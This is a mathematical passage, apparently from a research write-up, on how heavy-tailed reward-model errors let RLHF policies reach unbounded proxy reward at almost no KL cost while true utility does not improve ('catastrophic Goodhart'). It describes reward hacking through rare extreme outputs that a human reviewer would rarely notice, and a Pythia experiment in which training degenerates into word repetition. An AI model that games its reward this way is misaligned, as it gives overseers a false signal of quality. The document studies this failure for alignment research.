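This error is long-tailed because its hazard rate tends to 0. All its moments are finite because h(x) is at least x times the hazard rate at x, and that rate falls extremely slowly.

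To see why it is not subexponential, take a late piece from a to b with hazard rate r, and let H = h(a). Suppose X₁ equals some t between a and b − a. The density of X₁ at t times the probability that X₂ exceeds b − t is

F̄(b)·r·exp(ra − H),

which is the same for every t in that range and at least F̄(b)·r·exp(−H). The range has length b − 2a, which is at least exp(H)/r because a is at most H/r. Sums of two middling errors therefore add at least about F̄(b) to the probability of exceeding b, on top of the 2F̄(b) from a single large error. The ratio in the definition is thus at least about 3 at the end of every late piece, so it cannot tend to 2.

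Foss and colleagues call the heavy-tailed distributions that are not subexponential "distinctly pathological", and an exponential piece that runs to 10⁵³ supports the description.

### Which results need which class?

The KL-regularized optimum fails whenever the error is heavy-tailed, because the normalizer is infinite whether the tail falls smoothly or in steps. A different theorem by Kwa and colleagues, about selecting outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, assumes that the error is subexponential.

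The theorem that some policies combine arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence uses a slightly narrower definition of "heavy-tailed" than the MGF definition. It requires exp(λx)F̄(x) to tend to infinity for every positive λ, or equivalently h(x)/x to tend to 0. The MGF definition requires only an infinite upper limit for every positive λ, so exp(λx)F̄(x) must exceed every bound at arbitrarily large x but can fall back in between.

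All long-tailed errors satisfy the narrower definition, and so does the lognormal on powers of 2, but an error with wider gaps between its possible values may not. Let X take only the values 2, 16, 65,536, 2⁶⁴ and so on, each the fourth power of the one before, with probabilities proportional to exp(−√x). All its moments are finite, and its MGF is infinite for every positive λ. Just below a possible value v, the tail is roughly exp(−√v), which is far above any decaying exponential when v is large. At v itself, the tail drops to roughly exp(−v²), because the next possible value is v⁴. So exp(λx)F̄(x) is close to 0 at x = v for large v, and it does not tend to infinity as x grows.

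Their argument still works for this error if we choose the thresholds with care. Shift the reward so that its mean is 0, and pick a positive number c and a threshold t above c. Now raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, multiplying all of them by the same factor, and scale down the rest to compensate. The rewards above t contribute at least (c/t)·t = c to the new mean, and as t grows the whole mean approaches c or more. For large t, the KL divergence is at most about

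(c/t)·ln(1/F̄(t)) = c·h(t)/t.

Under the narrower definition, this bound tends to 0 as t increases. Under the MGF definition, h(t)/t may tend to 0 only along some sequence of thresholds t₁, t₂, …, but the proof can use only those thresholds, because the bound on the mean holds along any sequence that goes to infinity. The theorem is therefore true for every heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean.

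In the example with wide gaps, the KL divergence depends heavily on the threshold. With c = 10 and a threshold just below 65,536, the mean rises by about 10 with a KL divergence of about 0.04 nats. With the threshold at exactly 65,536, the policy would have to produce rewards of 2⁶⁴ or more, and the KL divergence would be about 655,000 nats.

The table shows where the examples fall. All of them have finite moments of every order.

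| Error | Heavy-tailed (no MGF) | h(x)/x → 0 | Long-tailed | Subexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | no | no | no | no |
| exp(−√x) on 2, 16, 65,536, … | yes | no | no | no |
| Lognormal on powers of 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Joined exponential pieces | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Weibull with k < 1, lognormal, tail exp(−x/ln x) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Conflicting names

In high-dimensional statistics, "sub-exponential" errors are light-tailed. The "sub" refers to the size of the tail, which is at most a constant times some decaying exponential. In the probability theory of heavy tails, "sub" means that the tail decays more slowly than an exponential. No error belongs to both classes, and some, such as the lognormal on powers of 2, belong to neither.

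The hyphen does not reliably distinguish the two meanings, since Finkelshtein and Tkachov write "sub-exponential" for the heavy-tailed class. A reader has to check the definition, because a guarantee for "sub-exponential rewards" in the statistical sense excludes lognormal errors, while a theorem about subexponential errors in the heavy-tailed sense applies to them.

"Heavy-tailed" also has several meanings. The Mathematical Association of America's review of Foss and colleagues' book describes common usage as fuzzy and dependent on context. Some authors reserve the word for errors with infinite variance, others for errors with at least one infinite moment, and still others for errors that follow a power law, which are also called "fat-tailed". For positive errors, the MGF definition covers all of these cases, because a single infinite moment makes the MGF infinite.

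The narrower meanings all exclude the lognormal and the Weibull with k below 1. If "heavy-tailed" means infinite variance, a lognormal reward error is not heavy-tailed, even though KL-regularized training on it has no finite optimum at any β.

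## What happens to the optimum when the error is lognormal or Weibull?

If the errors are lognormal, or Weibull with shape k below 1, the normalizer is infinite at every β, so the tilted policy does not exist. The objective then has no upper limit, even among policies that are almost identical to the base policy.

### The best achievable score

The Gibbs variational formula gives the best achievable value of the objective at penalty strength β:

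sup { E_q[U] − β·KL(q‖p) } = β log E[exp(U/β)].

Here q ranges over all policies with finite KL divergence from the base policy p, E_q is an average over outputs of q, and E is an average over outputs of p. The supremum (sup) is the smallest number that no policy's score exceeds, or infinity if the scores have no upper limit. The earlier derivation gave the same value, β log Z, but only for finite Z.

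Probability theorists often call this the Donsker–Varadhan formula. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) credits the principle to Gibbs's work on statistical physics, with later rigorous treatments by Kullback and Sanov. In finance, where U would be a loss, analysts call the right-hand side the entropic risk measure. Jin, Laeven and colleagues (2024) point out in *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures* that this measure is infinite for heavy-tailed losses.

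Even when Z is finite, a best policy may not exist. According to *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026), the tilted policy reaches the supremum if the reward also has a finite mean after tilting. Suppose the base density of the reward is proportional to exp(−x)/x² for x above 1, and β = 1. Tilting cancels the exponential and leaves the density x^(−2), so the mean reward and the KL divergence are both infinite. The supremum is 1.91, and policies can get arbitrarily close to it, but none reaches it. This happens only at the boundary of the range of tilts where Z is finite.

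The right-hand side of the formula is infinite for lognormal errors and for Weibull errors with k below 1. *Average optimality for risk-sensitive control with general state space* (2007) gives the formula for every reward with a lower or an upper bound, without assuming that the exponential average is finite. These errors are never negative, so a reward consisting only of error has a lower bound, and the left-hand side must be infinite too.

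### Raising a cap on the reward

There is also a direct proof that works for every heavy-tailed reward, including those with no lower bound. We replace U with the capped reward U_m = min(U, m) and then let m grow.

- The average E[exp(U_m/β)] is at most exp(m/β), so it is finite. The capped problem therefore has a best policy, which we can call t_m, and its score on the capped reward is β log E[exp(U_m/β)].
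- The original reward is never lower than the capped one, so t_m scores at least as much on U as on U_m.
- As m grows, exp(U_m/β) rises to exp(U/β) for every output. By the monotone convergence theorem, its average rises to E[exp(U/β)], which is infinite.

The scores of the policies t_m are therefore unbounded above. Each policy has a finite KL divergence, and a finite average reward if the base policy has one, so the proof does not depend on a policy with infinite reward.

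The table shows the best score on the capped reward when the reward is a lognormal error with σ = 1 and the penalty is very strong (β = 100).

| Cap m | Base chance of an error above m | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.67 |
| 4,000 | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 286 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 5,453 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴³ | 990,102 |

With a cap of 1,000, the penalty seems to work very well, because the best score is barely above the base policy's average reward of 1.65. But with a cap of 10,000, almost all of the best policy's outputs have errors near or above the cap.

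A cruder policy explains these numbers. If a policy draws only outputs whose reward exceeds m, in their original proportions, its average reward is at least m and its KL divergence is −log F̄(m) = h(m). Its score is therefore at least

m − β·h(m).

For a Weibull error with k = 1/2, the score is m − β√m, which is positive once m exceeds β² and then grows without limit. For a lognormal error, h(m) is roughly (ln m)²/2, so the penalty grows even more slowly. For any heavy-tailed reward, h(m)/m goes to 0 along some sequence of m that goes to infinity, and the score goes to infinity along that sequence.

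### Can true utility cancel the error?

These proofs require the whole reward U = V + X to be heavy-tailed, and so far we know this only when V is independent of X or has a lower bound. It also holds whenever V has a light lower tail, meaning that E[exp(−λV)] is finite for some positive λ, even if V depends on X. A normal V satisfies this condition, although it has no lower bound.

To prove it, write X as U − V. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

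E[exp(λX)] = E[exp(λU)·exp(−λV)] ≤ √( E[exp(2λU)] · E[exp(−2λV)] ).

The left-hand side is infinite for every positive λ, because X is heavy-tailed. The last factor is finite when λ is small, because V has a light lower tail. So E[exp(2λU)] is infinite for every small λ. It is also infinite for every larger λ, since exp(λu) is at most 1 + exp(λ′u) whenever λ′ is larger than λ. The argument holds for any dependence between V and X.

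Cancellation therefore requires V to have a heavy lower tail. For example, if X is lognormal and V = N − X with N normal, then U = N and the regularized problem has an ordinary optimum, but only because V falls by almost exactly as much as the error rises.

### An infinite reward at almost no KL cost

To keep the calculations short, we assume from here on that the reward is pure error. We consider a policy that usually behaves like the base policy but, with a small probability ε, draws its reward from the Pareto density g(x) = x^(−2) for x > 1. Its average reward is infinite for every ε > 0, because x·x^(−2) = 1/x has an infinite integral over x > 1.

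The KL divergence is convex, so the mixture's divergence from the base policy is at most ε·KL(g‖p). To compute KL(g‖p), let y = ln x. Under the Pareto density, y is an exponential variable with mean 1. If p is the standard lognormal density, then

log( g(x)/p(x) ) = y²/2 − y + ½ log(2π).

The averages of y² and y are 2 and 1, so KL(g‖p) = 1 − 1 + 0.92 = 0.92 nats. For a Weibull error with k = 1/2,

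log( g(x)/p(x) ) = exp(y/2) − 3y/2 + log 2,

and since exp(y/2) averages 2, KL(g‖p) = 2 − 1.5 + 0.69 = 1.19 nats.

The mixture's KL divergence is therefore at most 0.92ε nats for the lognormal and 1.19ε nats for the Weibull. With ε = 0.001 and β = 1,000,000, the KL penalty for the lognormal is at most 919, but the average reward is still infinite.

This trick fails if the base error is exponential. The log ratio then contains x itself, whose average under g is infinite, so the KL divergence is infinite. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, give a general rule for a base density exp(−φ(x)). A new distribution with finite entropy has finite KL divergence from the base exactly when its average of φ(x) is finite. For an exponential error, φ(x) is x, so a finite KL divergence requires a finite mean. For a Weibull error with k below 1, φ(x) grows like x^k, and for a lognormal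 error it grows like (ln x)²/2. The KL penalty around such an error therefore controls the average of x^k or (ln x)², which can be small even when the average of x is enormous.

Light-tailed errors cannot behave this way. The Gibbs formula implies, for every policy q and every positive λ,

E_q[X] ≤ ( KL(q‖p) + log E[exp(λX)] ) / λ.

The bound on the mean is finite if the exponential average is finite for at least one λ > 0. *Uncertainty Quantification for Markov Processes via Variational Principles and Functional Inequalities* (2018) states the consequence that every distribution at a finite KL divergence has a finite mean when the MGF is finite around zero. For a heavy-tailed error, the exponential average is infinite for every λ > 0, so the bound gives no information.

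The mean of the Pareto mixture diverges slowly, however. If the Pareto density is cut off at a million, its mean is only 13.8, and a policy that samples from it 1% of the time gains about 0.12 over the lognormal base. Other policies can achieve much larger finite gains at a small KL divergence.

### Kwa and colleagues' construction

Kwa and colleagues put the extra probability directly on rewards above a high threshold. They prove in their Theorem 1 that for any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean, and any positive M and ε, another distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε.

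We reuse the earlier construction, with the mean shifted to 0 and a threshold t > c > 0. It multiplies the probabilities of rewards above t by (c/t)/F̄(t), so that they total c/t. It multiplies all other probabilities by (1 − c/t)/(1 − F̄(t)).

The new mean is exactly

(c/t − F̄(t)) · ( E[X | X > t] − E[X | X ≤ t] ).

The first factor is the amount of probability moved from below t to above it. The second is the average distance it moves, which is more than t because E[X | X > t] exceeds t and E[X | X ≤ t] is negative. For large t, the new mean is therefore greater than c − t·F̄(t). Because the base mean is finite, t·F̄(t) tends to 0 as t grows, so the new mean is at least c in the limit.

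Within each of the two groups the ratio of new to old probability is constant, so the KL divergence has only two terms:

(c/t) log( (c/t)/F̄(t) ) + (1 − c/t) log( (1 − c/t)/(1 − F̄(t)) ).

The first term is at most c·h(t)/t, the bound from the earlier sketch, and the second tends to 0. The theorem follows by choosing c above M and then a threshold t high enough that the KL divergence is below ε.

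The next table gives the KL divergence in nats for c = 10. For simplicity, we leave the errors unshifted. The mean rises by 10 to 12.3 in every case.

| Error | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.0009 |
| Weibull, k = 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.0099 |
| Exponential | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Normal | 500 | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |

With exponential error, making the reward ten times larger lets the policy produce it a tenth as often for the same average reward, but the KL divergence added per occurrence, h(t) = t, is also ten times larger, so the total doesn't change. With normal error, h(t) grows like t²/2, so choosing a rarer and larger reward increases the total. With lognormal or Weibull error, h(t) grows so slowly that the total keeps falling as the reward gets rarer and larger.

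At t = 1,000,000, the new policy produces an extreme reward once in 100,000 outputs and otherwise behaves like the base policy. A person who reads 1,000 of its outputs has a 99% chance of seeing no extreme one. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a LessWrong post that presents the same theorems, originally called it impossible to tell such a policy from the base policy by watching its actions. A commenter objected that the extreme outputs would probably have to occur during training, where their rewards would stand out as outliers, and the post now says "difficult" instead. The objection is good for policies that learn by trial and error, but it concerns detection and does not affect the theorem.

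### Why a larger β or a small KL budget does not help

A larger β multiplies the KL penalty by a constant, which a higher threshold can always offset. With β = 100, a lognormal error and t = 1,000, the policy in the table gains about 11.6 in average reward but incurs a penalty of 21, so it is worse than the base policy. With t = 1,000,000, it gains 10.8 and the penalty is only 0.09. Even at β = 1,000,000, setting t = 10¹⁰ gives a gain of at least 10 for a penalty of about 0.25. The base policy exceeds that threshold with a probability of about 10⁻¹¹⁷, so a stronger penalty makes the policy rely on much rarer outputs, which matters if training cannot reach them.

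A hard limit on the KL divergence fails in the same way. Even with a limit of 0.01 nats, both heavy-tailed errors in the table allow a gain of 10, and larger gains require only a larger c and a higher threshold. Ziegler and colleagues' targets of 6 and 10 nats are 600 and 1,000 times larger than this limit.

Risk analysts knew of this problem before it came up in RLHF. They often want to know how large the expected loss could be if the true distribution lies within some KL divergence of their model. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, proved that this worst-case expected loss is infinite for every KL limit above zero when the exponential average is infinite at every tilt. The proof needs only a finite mean under the model, so the result covers every error that is heavy-tailed in the MGF sense, including the example with wide gaps between its values.

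Their proof truncates the distribution and then tilts it slightly. For a positive error, a version of it goes as follows. Cut the distribution off at n, and tilt what remains by λ. The KL divergence from the truncated distribution is

λ·(tilted mean) − log(truncated MGF at λ),

and the logarithm is not negative, so the divergence is at most λ times the tilted mean. For a KL limit d, choose λ so that this product equals d. The tilted mean is then d/λ. Now raise n. At any fixed λ the truncated MGF grows without limit, and the tilted mean grows with it, so the λ that keeps the product at d must shrink toward 0. The mean d/λ therefore goes to infinity. Truncation adds only −log(1 − F̄(n)) to the KL divergence, which tends to 0.

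For light-tailed errors, Breuer and Csiszár's usual solution is a single tilt, chosen so that the KL divergence equals the limit. If the limit is 0.01 nats, the mean of a normal error with variance 1 can rise by at most 0.14, and the mean of an exponential error with mean 1 can rise by at most 0.15.

Kruse and colleagues sharpen the result for lognormal errors and for Weibull errors with k below 1. They show that every KL ball around such a distribution (all distributions within a given KL divergence of it), however small, contains distributions with an infinite mean. Mixing a small enough amount of an infinite-mean distribution at finite KL divergence into the base brings the KL divergence as close to zero as one likes while keeping the mean infinite. The Pareto mixture is one example. In their spacecraft-planning application, which models a solar flare event as Weibull with k of about 0.40,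 a KL limit would make the worst case infinite. They construct new divergences to avoid this, and Zhang and colleagues propose Rényi divergence for RLHF for a similar reason.

An objective without an upper limit also does not single out one kind of policy, since two different families of policies reach arbitrarily high scores. The KL divergence goes to zero in Kwa and colleagues' construction, but it grows in the proof by capping because the policy produces extreme errors nearly all the time. For lognormal error with a cap of a million, it reaches about 99 nats. Kwa and colleagues expect the outcome to depend on training dynamics, and they think it more likely that reward and KL divergence both go to infinity than that the divergence vanishes.

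### From reward distributions to policies

Theorem 1 is about distributions of numbers, but a language model chooses tokens, the short pieces of text that make up an output. Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues shows that some policy actually achieves the high mean and low KL divergence. It makes the following assumptions about the task:

- Each action has a fixed result. In a language model, choosing a token simply appends it to the text.
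- Every output ends, either with an end marker or at a length limit.
- The reward depends only on the final state, which is the complete text.
- Under the base policy, the reward is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean.

The proof first multiplies the base probability of each complete output by one of the two factors from Theorem 1, depending on whether the output's reward is above t. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between the new and base distributions over outputs is the divergence between their reward distributions, plus the average divergence between their conditional distributions over outputs with the same reward. The second term is zero because outputs with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence is the same for outputs as for rewards.

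Next, one needs a model that generates these outputs token by token. Write w(y) for the factor that multiplies output y, and W(s) for the average of w over the base policy's completions of a partial text s. The new model should choose the next token a with probability

π(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · W(sa)/W(s),

where π₀ is the base policy and sa is the text s with a appended. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole output makes all the intermediate W terms cancel, which leaves the base probability times w(y), as required. With a lognormal reward, c = 10 and t = 1,000, w is about 0.99 for ordinary outputs and about 4 billion for extreme ones. The model thus favors any token that raises the chance of an extreme output, in proportion to how much it raises that chance.

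The KL divergence between the complete outputs is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so the average divergence per token is also below ε. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed penalizing changes in the states a policy visits instead of in its actions, because a small change in actions can lead to very different states. Kwa and colleagues note that a KL penalty on the visited states has the same weakness.

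The theorem relies on the assumption that each action has a fixed result. Suppose instead that every action draws its payoff from the same lognormal distribution, with mean 1.65. The payoff is heavy-tailed, but every policy has an average reward of 1.65, because no choice of actions makes a large payoff more likely. Random noise in the scores would be equally harmless to the average, since a policy cannot select for it. The theorem needs errors tied to particular outputs, as a reward model's errors are. When a language model uses tools or talks with people, part of the result is outside its control, so the theorem applies only to the extent that the model's choices determine which errors occur.

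## What happens to true utility?

With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the base policy. The proxy reward includes true utility V, but when V is light-tailed, a policy that close to the base policy cannot change the expected value of V by much.

### A bound on the change in utility

Suppose V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The Gibbs formula, which limited the mean of a light-tailed error, limits the mean of V in the same way. For every policy q and every positive λ,

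E_q[V] ≤ ( KL(q‖p) + log E[exp(λV)] ) / λ = KL(q‖p)/λ + λ/2,

because the MGF of V is exp(λ²/2). The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2·KL(q‖p)), which gives

E_q[V] ≤ √(2·KL(q‖p)).

Since −V has the same distribution as V, the average cannot fall below −√(2·KL(q‖p)) either. Both limits can be reached, because shifting the mean of V to m and changing nothing else gives a KL divergence of m²/2 nats.

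*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a more general version. If V is sub-Gaussian with variance factor σ², the bound is √(2σ²·KL). For somewhat heavier tails, such as exponential ones, the bound gains a term proportional to the KL divergence. Mroueh applies these bounds to rewards and concludes that a better training algorithm cannot exceed them, since they depend only on the tails under the base policy.

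For a lognormal error with σ = 1, the policy that produces errors above t = 1,000,000 once in 100,000 outputs raises the average error by 10.8 at a KL divergence of about 0.0009 nats. The average of V can therefore change by at most √0.0017, or about 0.042. With t = 1,000, the KL divergence is 0.21 nats and the limit rises to 0.65. These limits hold however V and X depend on each other.

Theorem 2 of Kwa and colleagues shows that, for every light-tailed V, the mean of V is bounded if the KL divergence is bounded, and returns to its base value as the divergence goes to 0. They prove this using the facts that exponential tilting reaches a given mean at the lowest KL divergence and that the tilted mean varies continuously. The inequality above also proves it. Shifting V so that its base mean is 0 and setting λ = √KL gives a bound on the mean of roughly √KL·(1 + Var(V)/2), because log E[exp(λV)]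 is about λ²/2 times the variance of V for small λ. This bound tends to 0 as the divergence does. It limits only how far the mean can rise, and limiting how far it can fall requires the lower tail of V to be light too.

By Corollary 1, when V is light-tailed and the errors make U heavy-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity while their KL divergence goes to 0 and their true utility approaches a value no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

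A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the 2023 forum post that began this line of work, objected to the word "catastrophic". The reader argued that ending up where one started is not a catastrophe, and that an AI company might even take the theorem as proof that over-optimization does no harm. A co-author replied that the word echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing one skill while it learns another. The co-author added that the base policy is a poor place to end up if training was meant to align the model, and that for a very capable system it might even be a disaster.

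### Selecting outputs above a threshold

The low-KL policies produce ordinary outputs plus a few extreme ones. They draw the extreme ones from the base policy's outputs with proxy reward U above t, in their original proportions, so the average utility of these outputs is E[V | U > t]. Sampling from the base policy and keeping only outputs with U above t is a simpler way to optimize, and it gives the same average utility.

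Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues states that E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t grows, under these conditions:

- X and V are independent;
- V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential;
- for some p > 1, t^p·F̄_V(t)/F̄_X(t) tends to 0, where F̄_V and F̄_X are the tail functions of V and X.

The last condition requires the tail of V to be lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t. For a standard normal V, the logarithm of F̄_V(t) is roughly −t²/2. That of F̄_X(t) is roughly −(ln t)²/(2σ²) for a lognormal error and exactly −t^k for a Weibull error. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore about

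p ln t − t²/2 + (ln t)²/(2σ²) or p ln t − t²/2 + t^k,

and both go to minus infinity for every p, every σ and every k below 1. We have already seen that these errors are subexponential, so the theorem applies to both.

The proof starts from the density of V among the selected outputs. An output with V = v passes the threshold if X exceeds t − v, so selection multiplies the base density f_V(v) by

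Q(v) = F̄_X(t − v)/F̄_X(t),

up to normalization. The proof has to show that ∫ v f_V(v) Q(v) dv tends to E[V], and that the same integral without the factor v tends to 1. It uses a distance a(t) that grows without limit, but slowly enough that the tail of X stays flat from t − a(t) to t + a(t). Such a distance exists because X is long-tailed. The line of possible values of V then splits into four regions.

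1. *V below −a(t).* Here Q(v) is less than 1, and because V has a finite mean, this region contributes almost nothing to the integral, with or without selection.
2. *V between −a(t) and a(t).* The tail of X is so flat that Q(v) is close to 1 throughout, and selection leaves this part of the distribution almost unchanged. In the limit it supplies all of E[V].
3. *V between a(t) and t − a(t).* To pass the threshold, V and X must both be fairly large. For two copies of a subexponential X, this is negligible compared with one copy exceeding t. V has a tail lighter by more than a factor of t, so the probability stays negligible after multiplication by v, which is less than t.
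4. *V above t − a(t).* V passes the threshold almost alone. The fourth condition makes this much rarer than passing through a large X, again even after multiplication by v.

Only the third region needs subexponentiality. The second needs just a long tail.

### Selection tilts utility by the hazard rate

How fast the utility of the selected outputs returns to the base value depends on the hazard rate of X at the threshold t. If F̄_X(x) = exp(−h(x)), then Q(v) = exp(h(t) − h(t − v)), which is close to exp(h′(t)·v) for moderate v. Selection therefore tilts the distribution of V exponentially, with the hazard rate h′(t) as the tilt.

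For a standard normal V there is an exact formula. The normal density φ satisfies vφ(v) = −φ′(v), so integrating by parts gives

∫ v φ(v) F̄_X(t − v) dv = ∫ φ(v) f_X(t − v) dv.

The right-hand side is the density of U at t. Dividing by P(U > t) shows that the average utility of the selected outputs is exactly the hazard rate of U at t. When t is large and X is lognormal, or Weibull with k below 1, this rate is almost the same as the hazard rate of X. The average of V is 0 under the base policy, and the table gives its value among the selected outputs for several thresholds.

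| Error X | t = 2 | t = 5 | t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.048 | 0.007 |
| Weibull, k = 1/2 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| Exponential | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normal | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 50 | 500 |

Mild selection improves V even with heavy-tailed errors, but stricter selection removes the improvement. At t = 100, selection with lognormal errors produces a KL divergence of about 13 nats. A policy with the same divergence could raise the average of V to 5.1, but selection raises it by only 0.048. Nearly all the remaining divergence comes from selecting for large errors.

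Kwa and colleagues tested this in a simulation. They drew N pairs of V and X, with standard deviations of 2 and 1 respectively, and kept the pair with the highest sum, increasing N from 1 to 65,536. With normal errors, the average V of the selected pair rose throughout. With lognormal errors, it rose at first but began to fall at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000, even though most of the variance in the reward came from true utility.

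Exponential error is again the borderline case. Its hazard rate is constant, so stricter selection neither raises nor lowers average utility. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove the same for a utility uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Beyond a certain threshold, the average utility is constant, and the correlation between utility and proxy among the selected outputs is exactly zero.

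When X and V are independent and the KL-regularized optimum exists, that optimum does better than selection. The weight exp(λU) is the product of exp(λX) and exp(λV), so the policy tilts V by the full λ, whatever the errors are. A standard normal V then averages 1/β. This is the idea behind Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues, in which the utility of the optimal policy goes to infinity as β goes to 0, if V has no upper bound and both V and X are light-tailed. (For exponential errors, β cannot go all the way to 0, because the optimum disappears at β = 1.)

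### Does training find these policies?

Corollary 1 proves that useless policies with high proxy reward exist, but not that training ends at one. If reward and KL divergence grow together, which Kwa and colleagues think is more likely, true utility V might grow too.

A policy with higher true utility can reach an equally high proxy reward. Let true utility V be standard normal and independent of the error X. Shifting the mean of V to 3 adds 4.5 nats of KL divergence, and adding very rare, very large errors as before then makes the proxy reward arbitrarily high while V still averages 3. Shifting the mean to −3 adds the same KL divergence and also allows an arbitrarily high proxy reward. The objective therefore has no upper limit, whether the average of V rises, falls or stays the same.

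At a fixed β, the objective still rewards improving V. Raising the mean of V from 0 to 1/β adds 1/(2β) to the score, the same as it would without errors, or 5 points when β = 0.1. But if errors already contribute a million points, those 5 may have little effect on training.

With a fixed KL budget, the incentives are worse. Kwa and colleagues argue this with a toy model in which a policy can adjust the quality of its responses, the frequency with which it exploits errors, and the size of those errors. Once the reward from errors is large, lowering quality frees KL divergence more cheaply than exploiting errors less often. We can make this quantitative. If the policy exploits errors of size s, one more nat spent on them adds about s/h(s) to the reward. A nat spent on quality adds 1/V, because quality V costs V²/2 nats. The best split makes the two equal, so

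V = h(s)/s.

For lognormal errors this is 0.027 at s = 1,000 and 0.0001 at s = 1,000,000. A KL budget of 6 nats, used entirely to improve quality, would have given V = 3.5. Developers who adjust β to hold the KL divergence near a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, are in this situation.

Kwa and colleagues expect the failure in two more cases. In the first, training maximizes a bounded function of the average reward, minus the KL divergence. A tiny divergence is enough to bring the bounded function close to its maximum, so all near-optimal policies have a KL divergence near zero and thus no gain in V. In the second, V and X compete for limited resources, and extreme optimization of their sum can lower V.

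Kwa and colleagues also ran one experiment in which they trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with a reward model standing in for true utility and an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The KL penalty was adaptive, with a target of 0.5. Midway through training, Pythia wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later, the proxy reward passed 10⁹ and Pythia filled its responses with the word. This looks more like a general collapse in quality than rare extreme outputs among normal ones, though they caution that the result depends on the training settings.

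### When error and utility depend on each other

Unlike Corollary 1, Theorems 4 and 5 assume independence. Kwa and colleagues concede that real errors probably violate this assumption, and a reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* called it implausible. The reviewer argued that proxies usually fail because they work in familiar situations and break in new ones. For example, an expert may judge ordinary research proposals well but be fooled by a superhumanly manipulative one.

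*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the appendix to that post, proves that selection never lowers average utility when the errors are independent of utility. For any fixed X = x, selection keeps only outputs with V ≥ t − x, which cannot lower the average of V, and the same then holds on average over all x.

Two examples with lognormal-sized errors show how much depends on this. In both, V is standard normal.

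- Let X = exp(V), so the best outputs also have the largest errors. Among outputs with U above 100, V averages about 4.8, compared with 0.048 under independence, and it keeps growing with the threshold.
- Let X be 0 when V is positive, and exp(|V|) or −exp(|V|) with equal probability when V is negative. The error is now unbiased at every level of V, and all its moments are finite. But among outputs with U above 100, V averages about −4.8, and it goes to minus infinity as the threshold rises.

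The second example follows a construction from the appendix. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that such a collapse is possible even if the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of V, as long as its tail gets thicker as V decreases.

A lighter-tailed error can do more harm than a heavier-tailed one when the error and true utility V are dependent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an exponential V with mean 1 and a power-law error that tends to be largest when V is near 0. Selection drives V toward 0, its minimum. At a threshold of 100, with a minimum error of 1, the average of V is about 10⁻⁴ if the tail of the error falls like x⁻², but about 10⁻⁶ if it falls like x⁻³. The lighter tail lowers V more because, in this model, it ties large errors more closely to low utility.

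Light-tailed errors can also stop true utility from growing if they depend on it. Kwa and colleagues let true utility V be standard normal. The error X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and is 0 otherwise. Strict selection then almost always picks outputs with V in that interval. They give the limit of E[V | U ≥ t] as 0, but it is actually 1, because a normal error still favors the upper end of the interval. Their point still holds, because V would grow without limit if the errors were independent and of the same size, so making the error smaller for the best outputs has made the result worse.

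Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing reward models eventually lowers true utility. Light-tailed errors that are independent of true utility should not have this effect, yet the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, because outputs with high error also tend to have features that people dislike.

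These examples concern selection. The low-KL policies of Corollary 1 still cannot raise the mean of a standard normal V by more than √(2·KL), even when X = exp(V), because that bound holds for any dependence between X and V.

### When utility is heavy-tailed too

The bound fails if V has no MGF. Theorem 1 then applies to V, so a policy can raise the average of V with as little KL divergence as it would need to raise the average of a heavy-tailed error. If the lower tail of V is heavy, policies with equally small KL divergence can make the average of V arbitrarily low.

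A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* asked what happens to utility in this case. One of its authors replied that it could be anything, because KL divergence places essentially no restriction on the mean of a heavy-tailed quantity. Predicting it requires a joint distribution for V and X and a different model of optimization. If V and X are independent and optimization selects for values above a threshold, the quantity with the lighter tail returns to its base average and the other goes to infinity, unless the two tails are very similar.

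Error and utility can count as "very similar" even when errors are twice as large as utility. Let V be lognormal with σ = 1, and let X be an independent lognormal error r times as large. Then F̄_V(t)/F̄_X(t) falls like t^(−ln r), so the fourth condition of Theorem 5 holds only if ln r > 1, or r above about 2.72. When r = 2, most selected outputs score highly because of error, but the average of V still grows, roughly like t^0.31. When r = 3, the average of V returns to its base value, though very slowly.

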